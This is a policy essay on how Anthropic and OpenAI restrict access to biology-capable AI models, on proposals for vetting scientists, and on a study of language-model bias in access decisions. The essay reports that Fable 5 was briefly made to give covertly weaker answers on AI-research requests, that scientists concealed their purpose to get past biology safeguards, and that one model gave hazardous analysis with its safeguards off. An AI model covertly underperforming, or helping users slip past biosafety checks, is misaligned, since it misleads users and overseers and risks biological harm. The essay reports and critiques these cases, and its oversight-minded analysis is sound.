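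If Anthropic had held back the whole release until it solved the biology problem, it would have lost revenue every week. Releasing the model with biology blocked removed most of this pressure to find a solution. But Anthropic replaced the classifier within two months, and it badly wants pharmaceutical companies as customers, so the remaining pressure was significant.

This matters little if the danger is small. Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. It also cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment and notes that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic was testing its own product, but its tests have had some outside scrutiny. According to IntuitionLabs, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's risk report, and the safeguards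 refused 94.2 percent of the hazardous prompts in SecureBio's benchmark.

Anthropic has also caught scientists trying to hide the purpose of their work to avoid its safeguards. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, in Tom's Guide, describes their requests, which came through a platform used by many life scientists, including virologists with links to civilian and military institutions. One case reportedly involved help with a grant proposal to genetically modify the chikungunya virus.

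The case supports vetting, because a classifier that checks one request at a time cannot assess the project behind it. It is also a reason not to vet by reputation, since the people Anthropic blocked seem to have been working scientists, and some may have had the kind of institutional address that reassures a reviewer.

### What a biologist loses by using Opus

The block slows research less when the fallback model is good, and over the summer it was quite good. Terminal-Bench-Science tests AI systems on scientific research tasks done on a computer. In Anthropic's September comparison, Opus 5 scored 29.0 percent and Fable 5 scored 24.7 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Fable 5's score is not a clean measure of that model, because Opus 5 completed any biology tasks that triggered the safeguards. Still, a scientist who fell back to Opus 5 in August probably lost little on tasks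 of this kind.

Fable 5.1 then scored 52.6 percent, opening a large gap. The table shows the most recent results, from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again differ only in their safeguards.

| Model | Scientific research tasks | Design of protein binders |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 58.7% | 82.6%, with safeguards off |
| Fable 5.2 | 74.6% | No score given |
| Mythos 5.1 | No score given | 79.1% |
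| Mythos 5.2 | 75.3% | 85.1% |

The public model does almost as well as the restricted one on general research tasks, so the safeguards can't have interfered with many of them. A climate scientist or astronomer loses almost nothing by not having Mythos.

In protein design, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards is nearly as good as Mythos 5.2 and better than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had limited to vetted users two months earlier. Anthropic had to switch off the safeguards to get that score, which members of the public cannot do. Its programme for vetted life scientists loosens the biology safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, which implies that the ordinary versions of Opus restrict some biology too. The safeguards may therefore limit a protein designer more than the difference between the models does. Anthropic has not given a score for Opus 5.5 on this test with its safeguards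 on, which would be the most relevant score for unvetted biologists.

Anthropic reports that nearly half of the protein binders designed by Mythos 5.1 worked, across 12 targets. On three of the targets, the binders attached ten times more strongly than the best entries in earlier public design competitions. One of the three was a protein on the surface of Nipah virus, which causes deadly outbreaks mainly in South and South-East Asia. If a laboratory in Bangladesh had asked Fable 5.1 to design a binder for the same protein, the system would have passed the request to Opus 5 because it involved molecular design. Scientists in affected areas would have had to persuade Anthropic, or someone with access, to take an interest.

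Some benefits reach laboratories without access. Mythos 5.1 rewrote the code of seven openly available biology models so that they ran up to 2.5 times faster with identical results, reducing estimated computing costs by 30 to 60 percent on some large analyses. Anthropic says academic laboratories often cannot afford engineers for such work, and it plans to release the improved code to everyone. Poor laboratories would gain most from cheaper computing, but Anthropic chose which models to improve.

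### The Life Sciences Verification Program

The Life Sciences Verification Program is Anthropic's trusted access programme for biologists. Vetted users get models whose biology safeguards allow professional research and development. All other safeguards stay in place, so vetted biologists get no extra help with computer security. According to IntuitionLabs, biology classifiers still run on the restricted models, but with a different threshold.

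Anthropic worked with the US government to develop the programme and enrol its first participants. In September IntuitionLabs described the programme as an invitation-only trial and said Anthropic had explained its vetting process only in outline. Mythos 5.1 was then available to "a set of US organizations", and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad. Foreign laboratories were therefore still waiting for access two months after the export order ended.

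Anthropic has since loosened the terms. It released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and life scientists can now apply for access. Anthropic's current description of the model refers to "vetted organizations" without limiting them to American ones.

| Date in 2026 | Public model | Biology on the public model | Access to the less restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
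| 9 June | Fable 5 | Almost all blocked | Glasswing partners and selected biologists |
| 7 August | Fable 5 | Everyday and teaching questions mostly allowed, research blocked | Approved US organisations |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | As in August | A set of US organisations, including the programme's first participants |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Biology safeguards still in place | Vetted organisations, by application |

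Wealthy laboratories cannot pay to skip the vetting, and no laboratory that passes it is charged extra. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The 10,000 free or discounted places announced in Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) do not include vetting. The same announcement says that the company's free research credits had so far gone largely to the biological sciences, the field in which its best public model is least useful.

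Anthropic also monitors use of the Mythos models, by default keeping prompts and answers for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. This may be awkward for a laboratory with unpublished results, and more so for a hospital with patient records. Anthropic is introducing an alternative for enterprise customers, in which the data stay in cloud storage that the customer controls and the customer's own staff carry out any human review. A drug company has such storage and staff, but a small biology department probably has neither and would have to accept the 30 days or not use the models. Until the alternative is ready, only some cybersecurity customers who already have an agreement that Anthropic stores nothing can keep it for Mythos 5.2.

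Neither the September announcement nor the current description of Mythos 5.2 gives the number of life-science organisations admitted, their countries or the share of applicants refused. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the programme favours famous institutions. Anthropic could publish counts by country and type of institution without identifying anyone. The only disparity on record is between countries, as every organisation with access to Mythos 5.1 was still in the United States in September.

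### How different applicants would fare

A small American university is, at least formally, the kind of applicant the programme is meant for. On its sign-up page, *Claude Mythos access*, Anthropic promises to notify people "if your organization may be eligible", and "organization" includes universities of any size. In September such a university would have struggled to get an invitation, which depended on whether anyone at Anthropic or in the government had heard of it. Now that it can apply, it is more likely to struggle with the paperwork.

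That paperwork could resemble the application for Anthropic's parallel programme for computer security. Anthropic asks those applicants for details of the organisation and the person applying, a description of their work, and a formal statement that they meet certain security controls. A small biology department could easily supply the details and the description, but the statement would require someone who knows how the university's computers are managed and has the authority to sign for them. If the life-science programme has similar requirements, a small university can probably still pass, but its scientists will have to spend more of their own time on the application than those at a university with a compliance office.

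Biologists without an institution, such as retired professors, scientists between posts and members of community laboratories, are in a much worse position. The sign-up page and the description of Mythos 5.2 both refer to organisations, so these biologists seem to be ineligible regardless of their purpose or record. The security programme shows that Anthropic can vet individuals, since it lets independent researchers apply in their own name, although only for one tier, called Defense access.

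There may be a good reason for the difference. An independent security researcher can point to published vulnerabilities, and the defensive tier limits what they can do. A biologist's institution usually controls the pathogens, equipment and safety inspections, and a reviewer cannot easily check a private laboratory. But much biology is done entirely on a computer, and a lower tier for that work, similar to Defense access, would admit some of the people now left out. For now, unaffiliated biologists can use Opus, or find a collaborator at a vetted institution if its terms allow it.

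The biology safeguard hardly affects a laboratory in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude, because the laboratory cannot use Fable, Mythos or the Opus models that other biologists fall back on. Abolishing vetting would not give it access, since its country would still not be on Anthropic's list of supported countries.

A laboratory in a supported country outside the United States could use Fable for everyday questions from August, but could not join the vetted programme while Mythos was limited to US organisations. Since November, the published terms have no longer excluded it. A US company and the US government built the programme together and began with institutions they could easily check, so it is unclear whether a university in Kampala will get an answer as quickly as one in California.

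### The hidden limit on AI research

Fable 5's other restriction on research applied to requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, its report on the model's tests and risks, that it would "limit Claude's effectiveness" for these requests. Fortune (2026) reported that users would still get an answer but would not be told that Anthropic had made it worse. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

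The target was fairly narrow. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes the system card's examples: building pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training a model), building infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Most academic AI researchers do none of these. But some university groups train language models from scratch, often so that other scientists can study a model that no company controls, and their requests can look very similar to a competitor's.

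Anthropic, quoted by Fortune, defended the restriction on the grounds that it "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". A hidden limit is harder to evade than a visible one because people trying to evade it cannot tell which wording worked, but it also misleads honest users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes critics' fear that academics would not be able to benchmark the model or use it for AI research in the public interest. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on training infrastructure and got a poor score could not have known whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had suppressed it. Published estimates of how much AI can speed up AI research, which governments use to judge risk, could therefore have been too low.

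According to Noqta, former Anthropic researcher Behnam Neyshabur argued that concentrating capabilities in this way slows science and disadvantages academic institutions and independent researchers who have no recourse. He was mainly describing a gap between AI companies and everyone else. A professor at Stanford and a doctoral student in Lagos would have received the same weakened answers, while Anthropic's own staff presumably did not.

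Anthropic reversed its policy about a day after the launch, announcing on the evening of 10 June that it would visibly send such requests to Opus 4.8 instead. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology to WIRED: "We made the wrong tradeoff". Willison, a software developer, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter Interconnects had criticised the release, added a note to its article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, praising the quick response but saying that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

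The hidden limit was in force too briefly to have spoiled much research. Under the visible one, academics who train language models get a weaker assistant for that part of their work, but they can now see which answers came from Opus and exclude them from a benchmark. Unlike biologists, they cannot apply for vetting, because Anthropic's two vetting programmes cover only computer security and the life sciences.

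## OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind and access for approved organisations

On 16 April 2026, two months before Anthropic released Fable 5, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI offered it only to organisations that passed a review. It has since opened the programme to foreign applicants and added a plan for American university laboratories, but it still sets the conditions and decides who meets them.

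### What GPT-Rosalind does

GPT-Rosalind helps with the early stages of research, such as searching the literature, analysing genetic data, choosing drug targets and planning experiments. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a test that the company ran with Dyno Therapeutics, which designs gene therapies. The model had to predict how RNA sequences would function and then generate new ones, using unpublished data that it could not have seen in training. The best of its ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at prediction and around the 84th at generation. Taking the best of ten makes the model look better than it would in practice, because a laboratory with a new problem does not know which of ten answers to trust.

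The improvement over OpenAI's general models is smaller. At launch, GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills. In June OpenAI released a version built on GPT-5.5 and compared the two models on tests it had designed. The table gives the results from OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind | Reduction in tokens used |
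|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 25.1% | 27.5% | 7.2% |
| Genomics and quantitative biology | 20.4% | 21.6% | 31% |
| Laboratory protocols | 55.8% | 63.2% | 5.3% |

On its *Rosalind* product page, OpenAI advertises a 53.7 percent increase in "performance per token" on the genomics test. Accuracy rose by only 1.2 percentage points, so most of the increase comes from using fewer tokens. A scientist with only GPT-5.5 would have got nearly as many right answers but used more tokens.

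The two models differ more in which questions they answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained the June version, unlike GPT-5.5, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. It did not train the model specifically in virology, and GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model with roughly ten times the computing budget, did better in that field. GPT-Rosalind's main advantage for a virologist was therefore that it refused fewer questions. If the tests in the table mostly leave out subjects that GPT-5.5 refuses to discuss, they understate what a virologist loses without access to GPT-Rosalind.

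Approved users can also run many copies of the model at once. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) describes a project by OpenAI, Scripps Research and the company PerturbAI in which nearly 2,000 copies of GPT-Rosalind analysed the effects of disrupting 1,947 genes, using data from about 7.7 million cells. The biological explanations they proposed still need laboratory tests. Much of the speed presumably came from running so many copies in parallel, which costs money whichever model a laboratory uses.

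### Who could apply at launch

At first, only US customers of Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, could qualify for access. OpenAI required them to do legitimate research with "clear public benefit", have strong safety oversight, and keep the model within a secure system.

OpenAI's application form, *Request access*, made these conditions more specific. Applicants needed a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by their own staff, and a named person accountable for safety. They had to limit access to people with an approved need and withdraw it promptly when that need ended. The person submitting the form also had to pass a government ID check and provide basic information about the business.

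The first partners included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, and the Allen Institute, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. OpenAI was also exploring protein and catalyst design with Los Alamos National Laboratory. All of these organisations are American and well funded, but they are weak evidence of who gets access because companies tend to name their most famous customers at a product launch. The announcement includes no figures for applications or refusals.

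The conditions are better evidence. A large drug company probably meets most of them already, since it has trade secrets to protect and regulators to satisfy. A university biology department usually has a misconduct policy but may have nobody who watches for insider threats. OpenAI has a separate programme for biologists who want to use its general models. Its terms, in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, give examples of controls such as regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and dividing sensitive duties between people, though a laboratory with three members can divide them only so far.

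Under the same terms, customers must report any suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. They must also compensate OpenAI if a third party makes a successful claim against it over use that broke the terms. Only government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt. A research university has lawyers who can assess the risk and perhaps insurance to cover it, whereas a small charity may decide that it cannot sign.

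A laboratory with three users can easily keep track of who has access, and its head may be able to agree to terms that a large university's lawyers would spend months reviewing. But OpenAI offers these routes to organisations and laboratories, so a biologist with no affiliation appears to be ineligible, as under Anthropic's verification programme.

### Why OpenAI vets organisations

OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which the company requires safeguards against severe harm. It trained the model to refuse requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. But OpenAI does not use automated monitors to block the model's dangerous answers in real time, as it does with its widely available models. Vetting is therefore the main safeguard, though OpenAI also looks for signs of misuse and can then restrict or revoke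 access.

OpenAI cares a lot about how applicants manage their staff and computers because an impostor, a malicious employee or someone with a stolen password could ask many dual-use questions before anyone intervened. Business checks make it harder for impostors to get in, and the other conditions reduce the risk from insiders and stolen passwords. An employer can also investigate and discipline its staff, which OpenAI cannot do.

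This choice of safeguards partly determines how much the access rules disadvantage small applicants. If OpenAI blocked more answers in real time, it could safely admit organisations with weaker internal controls, but the model would refuse more legitimate questions. Amgen would probably prefer the present arrangement. A small laboratory might well prefer a more restricted model to none, and OpenAI later introduced a similar tier.

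### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on 29 May, as Buntz reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (2026). The programme supports work such as early outbreak detection, epidemic modelling and vaccine development. OpenAI argues in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) that trusted defenders should build strong applications before less responsible people can use similar abilities for harm.

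OpenAI pays for access and chooses which developers receive it. Academic, non-profit and government-affiliated teams and small and medium-sized companies can apply, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. The first recipients included Fourth Eon Biosecurity and SecureDNA, which use the model to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The eligible organisations are more varied than the launch partners, and free access removes one obstacle for those with little money.

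OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* asks applicants how they will conduct the project responsibly, control access and share their results. OpenAI gives priority to teams with a clear plan for distributing what they make, which could help laboratories that never get access to the model. Unsuccessful applicants can revise and resubmit their proposals, but OpenAI does not give them detailed feedback, citing the number of applications. Teams that have never dealt with a Silicon Valley company would benefit most from that feedback.

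Alongside the sponsorship, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for "select U.S. government and allied partners". It names two American institutions, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, but no allied country. It offers sponsorship only to developers, so government partners may have to pay.

The sponsored programme is open to qualified applicants worldwide, so a public-health institute could apply even if its government did not qualify as an allied partner. OpenAI also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine organisation based in Oslo, which was helping respond to the Ebola outbreak then under way. People in the affected countries could benefit from a vaccine regardless of who used the model to develop it, but their scientists would still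 need their own approval to use GPT-Rosalind on questions the coalition was not studying.

The sponsorship may also influence what scientists study. Under this programme, a laboratory can get free access for epidemic modelling but not for research on sickle-cell disease. OpenAI also excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, and it uses the definition in a US executive order. Foreign participants must follow this definition even if their own governments define the research differently.

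### Access in late 2026

The restriction to US organisations lasted about seven weeks. In June OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide, citing the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk as an example. It also began offering an OpenAI-managed workspace to approved organisations without an Enterprise account. This removed one of the clearest advantages that large organisations had, months before Anthropic began accepting applications to its own programme for life scientists.

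OpenAI ended the model's trial period on 11 September, and published prices took effect on 5 October. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026), reported prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. On 15 October, OpenAI announced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. It published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) for the model's newest version on 30 October.

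By November there were several ways to apply for access besides the biodefence programme and the programme for general models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains these other routes.

| Programme | What it provides | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Rosalind Discovery | GPT-Rosalind-5.5, with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring than Research | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement |
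| Rosalind Research | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for frontier biology, and GPT-Rosalind-6 for a limited set of organisations | The same organisations, subject to a separate review |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | GPT-Rosalind, but without a connection to the laboratory's own software | Laboratories at US universities |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Free use of GPT-Rosalind | Teams in any country with defensive projects |
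| Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's general models for approved biology work | Organisations that pass vetting |

The Discovery tier covers much of biologists' daily work, including reviewing literature, analysing data, writing code and planning experiments. OpenAI can use it to admit an organisation that it would not trust with the Research version. The help page gives no admission figures, so it is not known how readily OpenAI does this.

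An applicant's country now matters mainly for academics. A professor in Ohio can apply through the Academic Plan, while a professor in Nairobi or Toronto with a similar project needs a university that has a business agreement with OpenAI, or a project that qualifies as biodefence. OpenAI also warns that one approval does not cover every department or laboratory that shares a university's email address, so a scientist at a famous institution can still lack access.

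### Who decides which scientists are legitimate

Nine days after GPT-Rosalind's launch, the Pakistani group Digital Rights Foundation objected to this kind of control in *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026). The group asked who defines "legitimate" users when private companies control access, and how researchers outside Western institutions will get fair treatment. The short notice reports that experts want stronger government oversight, but it does not name them or give an example of a scientist whom OpenAI refused.

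The objection applies fairly well to OpenAI's terms. To get GPT-Rosalind, an applicant must show a clear public benefit as well as safe working practices. A biologist who studies the genetics of an obscure beetle may pose no danger but still struggle to show a public benefit. OpenAI would then be judging the value of the research, which funders and other scientists normally do. Its programme for general models requires only a biology purpose that fits the institution's mission, which seems a fairer test of legitimacy.

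Approved scientists also depend on OpenAI's willingness to keep providing access. The terms for its general models let the company suspend access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. The GPT-Rosalind help page directs applicants who question a decision to the instructions in their decision notice or to customer support. It does not mention an appeal to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI has partly answered the objection that restricting access is unfair. It says in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* that AI's benefits "should not be concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs". It has since expanded that free-access programme, but the programme covers general models, and its members must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI answered more of the objection in June by opening GPT-Rosalind applications worldwide. Digital Rights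 Foundation had raised the objection when only US organisations could apply.

Someone has to decide who gets access to a model that could help make a weapon, and OpenAI knows better than most outsiders what its model can do. Government control would not necessarily be fairer to researchers outside the West, as the June order against Anthropic's foreign users showed. A public body could instead set the criteria and hear appeals while OpenAI ran the model. That would answer the complaint about private power, but a scientist in Karachi might still reasonably ask which country would control the public body.

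### What a refused scientist can still do

Scientists without access to GPT-Rosalind can still use many of the tools that OpenAI built around it. Rosalind Workbench, which provides data viewers and guided steps for analysing genetic sequences, does not require access to the model. At launch OpenAI also released a free plugin that connects its general models to more than 50 public databases and tools, including the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*.

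OpenAI's *ChatGPT rate card* lists a newer general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, while the Discovery tier still uses a model built on GPT-5.5. If no safeguard blocks the question, a scientist who was refused access to the Discovery tier may well get a better answer from GPT-6.2 Astra than an approved scientist gets from the tier's model. This is more likely because the differences between GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind were small in June.

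Substitutes are harder to find for dual-use work. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that earlier general model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information when OpenAI's external safeguards were off, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations. That is a good reason to keep the safeguards on public models, but a scientist who tracks dangerous mutations to prepare for an outbreak may need the same analysis.

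Such a scientist could instead apply for vetted access to the general models, which covers a broad range of uses, including public-health work, vaccine development and supervised teaching. But an organisation that OpenAI turned down because of weak internal controls would face similar conditions there. A colleague at an approved organisation who runs queries for an outside laboratory may put their own institution's access at risk, because OpenAI limits approved organisations to internal work by authorised staff and forbids them to share login details.

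## Proposals to vet users of biological AI tools

Anthropic and OpenAI have staff to decide which biologists may use their models. Many biological AI tools come from university groups, foundations and small companies, which often have no such staff. Two proposals from early 2026 describe how these developers could vet users. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, proposes that developers check each scientist. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that the scientist's institution vouch for them, which is harder on scientists at little-known institutions.

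Vetting currently covers few of these tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3 percent had any safeguards. In another study it cites, 23 percent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. Anyone can download a fully open-source tool, including scientists at poor universities and people planning an attack. Developers cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded, so the proposals would mostly apply to new tools. Laboratories that rely on free downloads could then face checks they did not face for existing tools.

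### The NTI framework

Carter and Butchello interviewed developers, funders and biosecurity experts, and more than 30 people contributed to the report. The framework bases the strictness of vetting on how much the tool could help someone cause harm and how much of the tool the user receives. A user can either download the full model or send requests over the internet to a model that stays on the developer's computers (hosted access).

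| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use it through hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or genetic sequences, not validated by experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy that can evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
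| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on different variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

A tool may belong at a higher level if its developer trained it on new laboratory data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism. Above level 1, hosted access requires one step less vetting than a download. The developer can watch for unusual use of a hosted tool and keep its safeguards in place, but a user who downloads a tool can remove them.

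The checks build on one another. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and some affiliation with an institution or group that has a legitimate interest in such tools. The user can show this with an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation. A reviewer who does not know the institution can look at its website.

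Users who need a reason for access must also give stronger proof of identity, such as a video call or government ID. The reviewer then looks for evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications, conference talks or an ORCID record (ORCID is a free online identifier for researchers). Users should also have completed a training course on preventing misuse, if one exists. For a level 4 download, the reviewer also checks the project through grant documents, evidence of institutional support or oversight, or confirmation from a colleague who knows the plans.

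These checks are fairly light. Companies that sell synthetic DNA often ask for a signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer before they fill a high-risk order. Carter and Butchello don't ask for this even at level 4, reasoning that an AI tool supplies only a design, while a DNA company supplies physical material. Their framework also doesn't require the controls on insider misuse that OpenAI requires of organisations applying for GPT-Rosalind.

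These tools are hard to use, which currently offers some protection too, but that may not last. Jaime Yassif of NTI expects them to become much easier for non-experts to use as they merge with general AI systems.

The framework's two main principles are equitable access and matching access to risk. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. They therefore offer their lists of evidence as guidance and rely on reviewers to decide in good faith. Several of the people they interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to assess applications because automated checks would miss legitimate users.

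Flexible vetting takes more time, however. A reviewer can approve someone with a familiar university's email address in seconds but may need an hour to confirm that a small college exists and employs the applicant. If the developer has not paid for that hour, the application may wait.

Vetting also costs money, and poor institutions that develop tools would have to pay some of it. Small organisations in the NTI case studies mentioned hosting fees, legal fees for licence agreements and staff time to verify each user, whereas US national laboratories already had the computers, lawyers and procedures. Carter and Butchello think even the simple registration needed at level 2 could be hard to maintain at institutions with few resources or high staff turnover. A small laboratory that built a level 3 tool might have to find a larger organisation to distribute it, or keep it private.

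### Institutions that vouch for their scientists

Nobody can reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, and software that compares designs with known pathogens misses dangerous ones that resemble no known pathogen. Feldman and his co-authors therefore want to check the user as well as the design. They model these checks on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering.

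The scheme has three tiers:

1. A researcher applies through their own institution, which confirms who they are, what their job is and why they need the tool. The host, meaning the organisation that runs the tool, keeps a list of institutions whose word it accepts.
2. Software screens what the tool produces. If a design resembles part of a pathogen, a person compares it with the purpose the researcher declared. Someone developing an influenza vaccine could carry on, while someone who claimed to study mitochondrial genomes would face a closer review.
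3. The host monitors each user over months for behaviour that does not fit their stated research. A person must make any decision to suspend access.

Each host decides which institutions to trust. Feldman and colleagues suggest four signs of trustworthiness: a biosafety committee, federally funded research that is subject to oversight, a good compliance record, and an existing relationship with the host. The last three favour institutions already well connected, and the funding criterion favours American ones. For the most advanced tools, such as those that design whole genomes, Feldman and colleagues accept that stricter requirements could effectively limit access to institutions with proven oversight.

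An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who cause problems could lose access for all its researchers. Hosts would also share lists of excluded people and institutions, so that nobody could move to another platform after misusing a tool. Sharing the lists makes the penalty serious, but one host's mistake could shut a scientist out of every platform that uses them. The proposal leaves the appeals process to each host.

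Researchers without a trusted institution can ask one to sponsor them. The sponsor vets the person and their project, takes responsibility for oversight, and risks its own standing if something goes wrong. The version of *Know your scientist* published in *Frontiers in Microbiology* in April adds an option for start-ups and small biotechnology firms to pay an outside organisation to vet and vouch for them.

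Feldman and colleagues expect little inconvenience for legitimate researchers, who already need institutional approval for grants and laboratory work. That is plausible at a university with an office for such approvals. They also see little reason to give unaffiliated people independent access to tools that could design a pandemic pathogen, since most designs are useless until a laboratory tests them. This seems right for tools that dangerous, but it is less convincing for safer tools that a retired biologist might use to analyse published data.

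### A hypothetical example: two virologists

Suppose Anna and Mariam are equally skilled virologists who study Lassa fever, a disease endemic in West Africa. Both want to use a level 4 tool that predicts how mutations change the virus. Anna works at a large US university. Mariam's small university, in a low-income country, has no biosafety office and no email system of its own, so she uses a free email address.

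| Check | Anna | Mariam |
|---|---|---|
| **NTI: affiliation** | Her university email address is enough | A reviewer has to accept her explanation or research her university |
| **NTI: identity** | Shows a government ID | Shows a government ID |
| **NTI: place in the scientific community** | Publications or an ORCID record | The same |
| **NTI: specific project (downloads only)** | Grant documents and institutional oversight | Perhaps no grant and little oversight, but a colleague can confirm her plans |
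| **Know Your Scientist: trusted institution** | Biosafety committee and US federal grants | No biosafety committee and probably no US federal grants or link to the host |
| **Know Your Scientist: endorsement** | Her university vouches for her | The host may not accept her university's word |
| **Know Your Scientist: alternative** | Not needed | Sponsorship by a trusted institution |

The NTI framework treats Anna and Mariam differently at the first check, because only Anna's email address proves her affiliation. An email address is not evidence of skill or intentions, and a conscientious reviewer can correct for the difference within the rules. The project check is a bigger risk for Mariam, because Carter and Butchello do not specify whether a reviewer needs all the listed evidence or only some of it. She passes if a colleague's confirmation is enough, but fails if the reviewer insists on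 institutional oversight. She can avoid the project check by using the tool through hosted access, which requires only a reason.

Under *Know Your Scientist*, Mariam can be turned down before anyone considers her as an individual. Her free email address hardly matters, because her university would confirm her identity. But the host has no reason to trust her university, and nothing in her own record can change that. She would need a sponsor such as Anna's university, whose lawyers may see only risk in vouching for a stranger. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk, so a university that was merely too busy to help could damage Mariam's chances elsewhere.

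The missing biosafety office is a security concern as well as a sign of poverty. If Mariam grew altered viruses, nobody at her university would be responsible for checking the work. But she may only want to analyse sequences on a computer and send the results to a partner laboratory that has a biosafety committee. A host could ask where any experiments will take place, which would address the danger more directly than asking whether her university has a committee.

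### Language models as gatekeepers

Developers with many applicants and few staff may be tempted to let an AI system read the applications. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) tested whether language models treat researchers differently based on their country and academic rank. They told five models to act as a professor who had received requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV.

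In a pilot, each model was given requests one at a time and approved them all, whatever the requester's country. The researchers then made the models choose between two requesters who differed only in their country. They paired each of 32 countries in the Global North with each of 80 in the Global South, for three kinds of request and four academic ranks, and presented every pair in both orders. This produced 304,429 usable decisions.

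| Model | Chose the Global South requester | Estimated share when both countries had equal income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 11–13% |

The three large models mostly favoured researchers from poorer countries. Their choices followed national income more closely than the label "Global South", which in this classification includes rich countries such as Qatar and Singapore. When a Global South country was ten times richer, the odds that a large model would choose its researcher were nine to ten times lower. The two small open-weight models favoured researchers from the Global North even when incomes were equal.

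Across all five models, listing the Global South researcher first multiplied the odds of choosing them by 4.5. Claude declined to choose in 3.3 percent of cases, typically on the grounds that choosing by nationality is discriminatory, but it made such choices in the rest.

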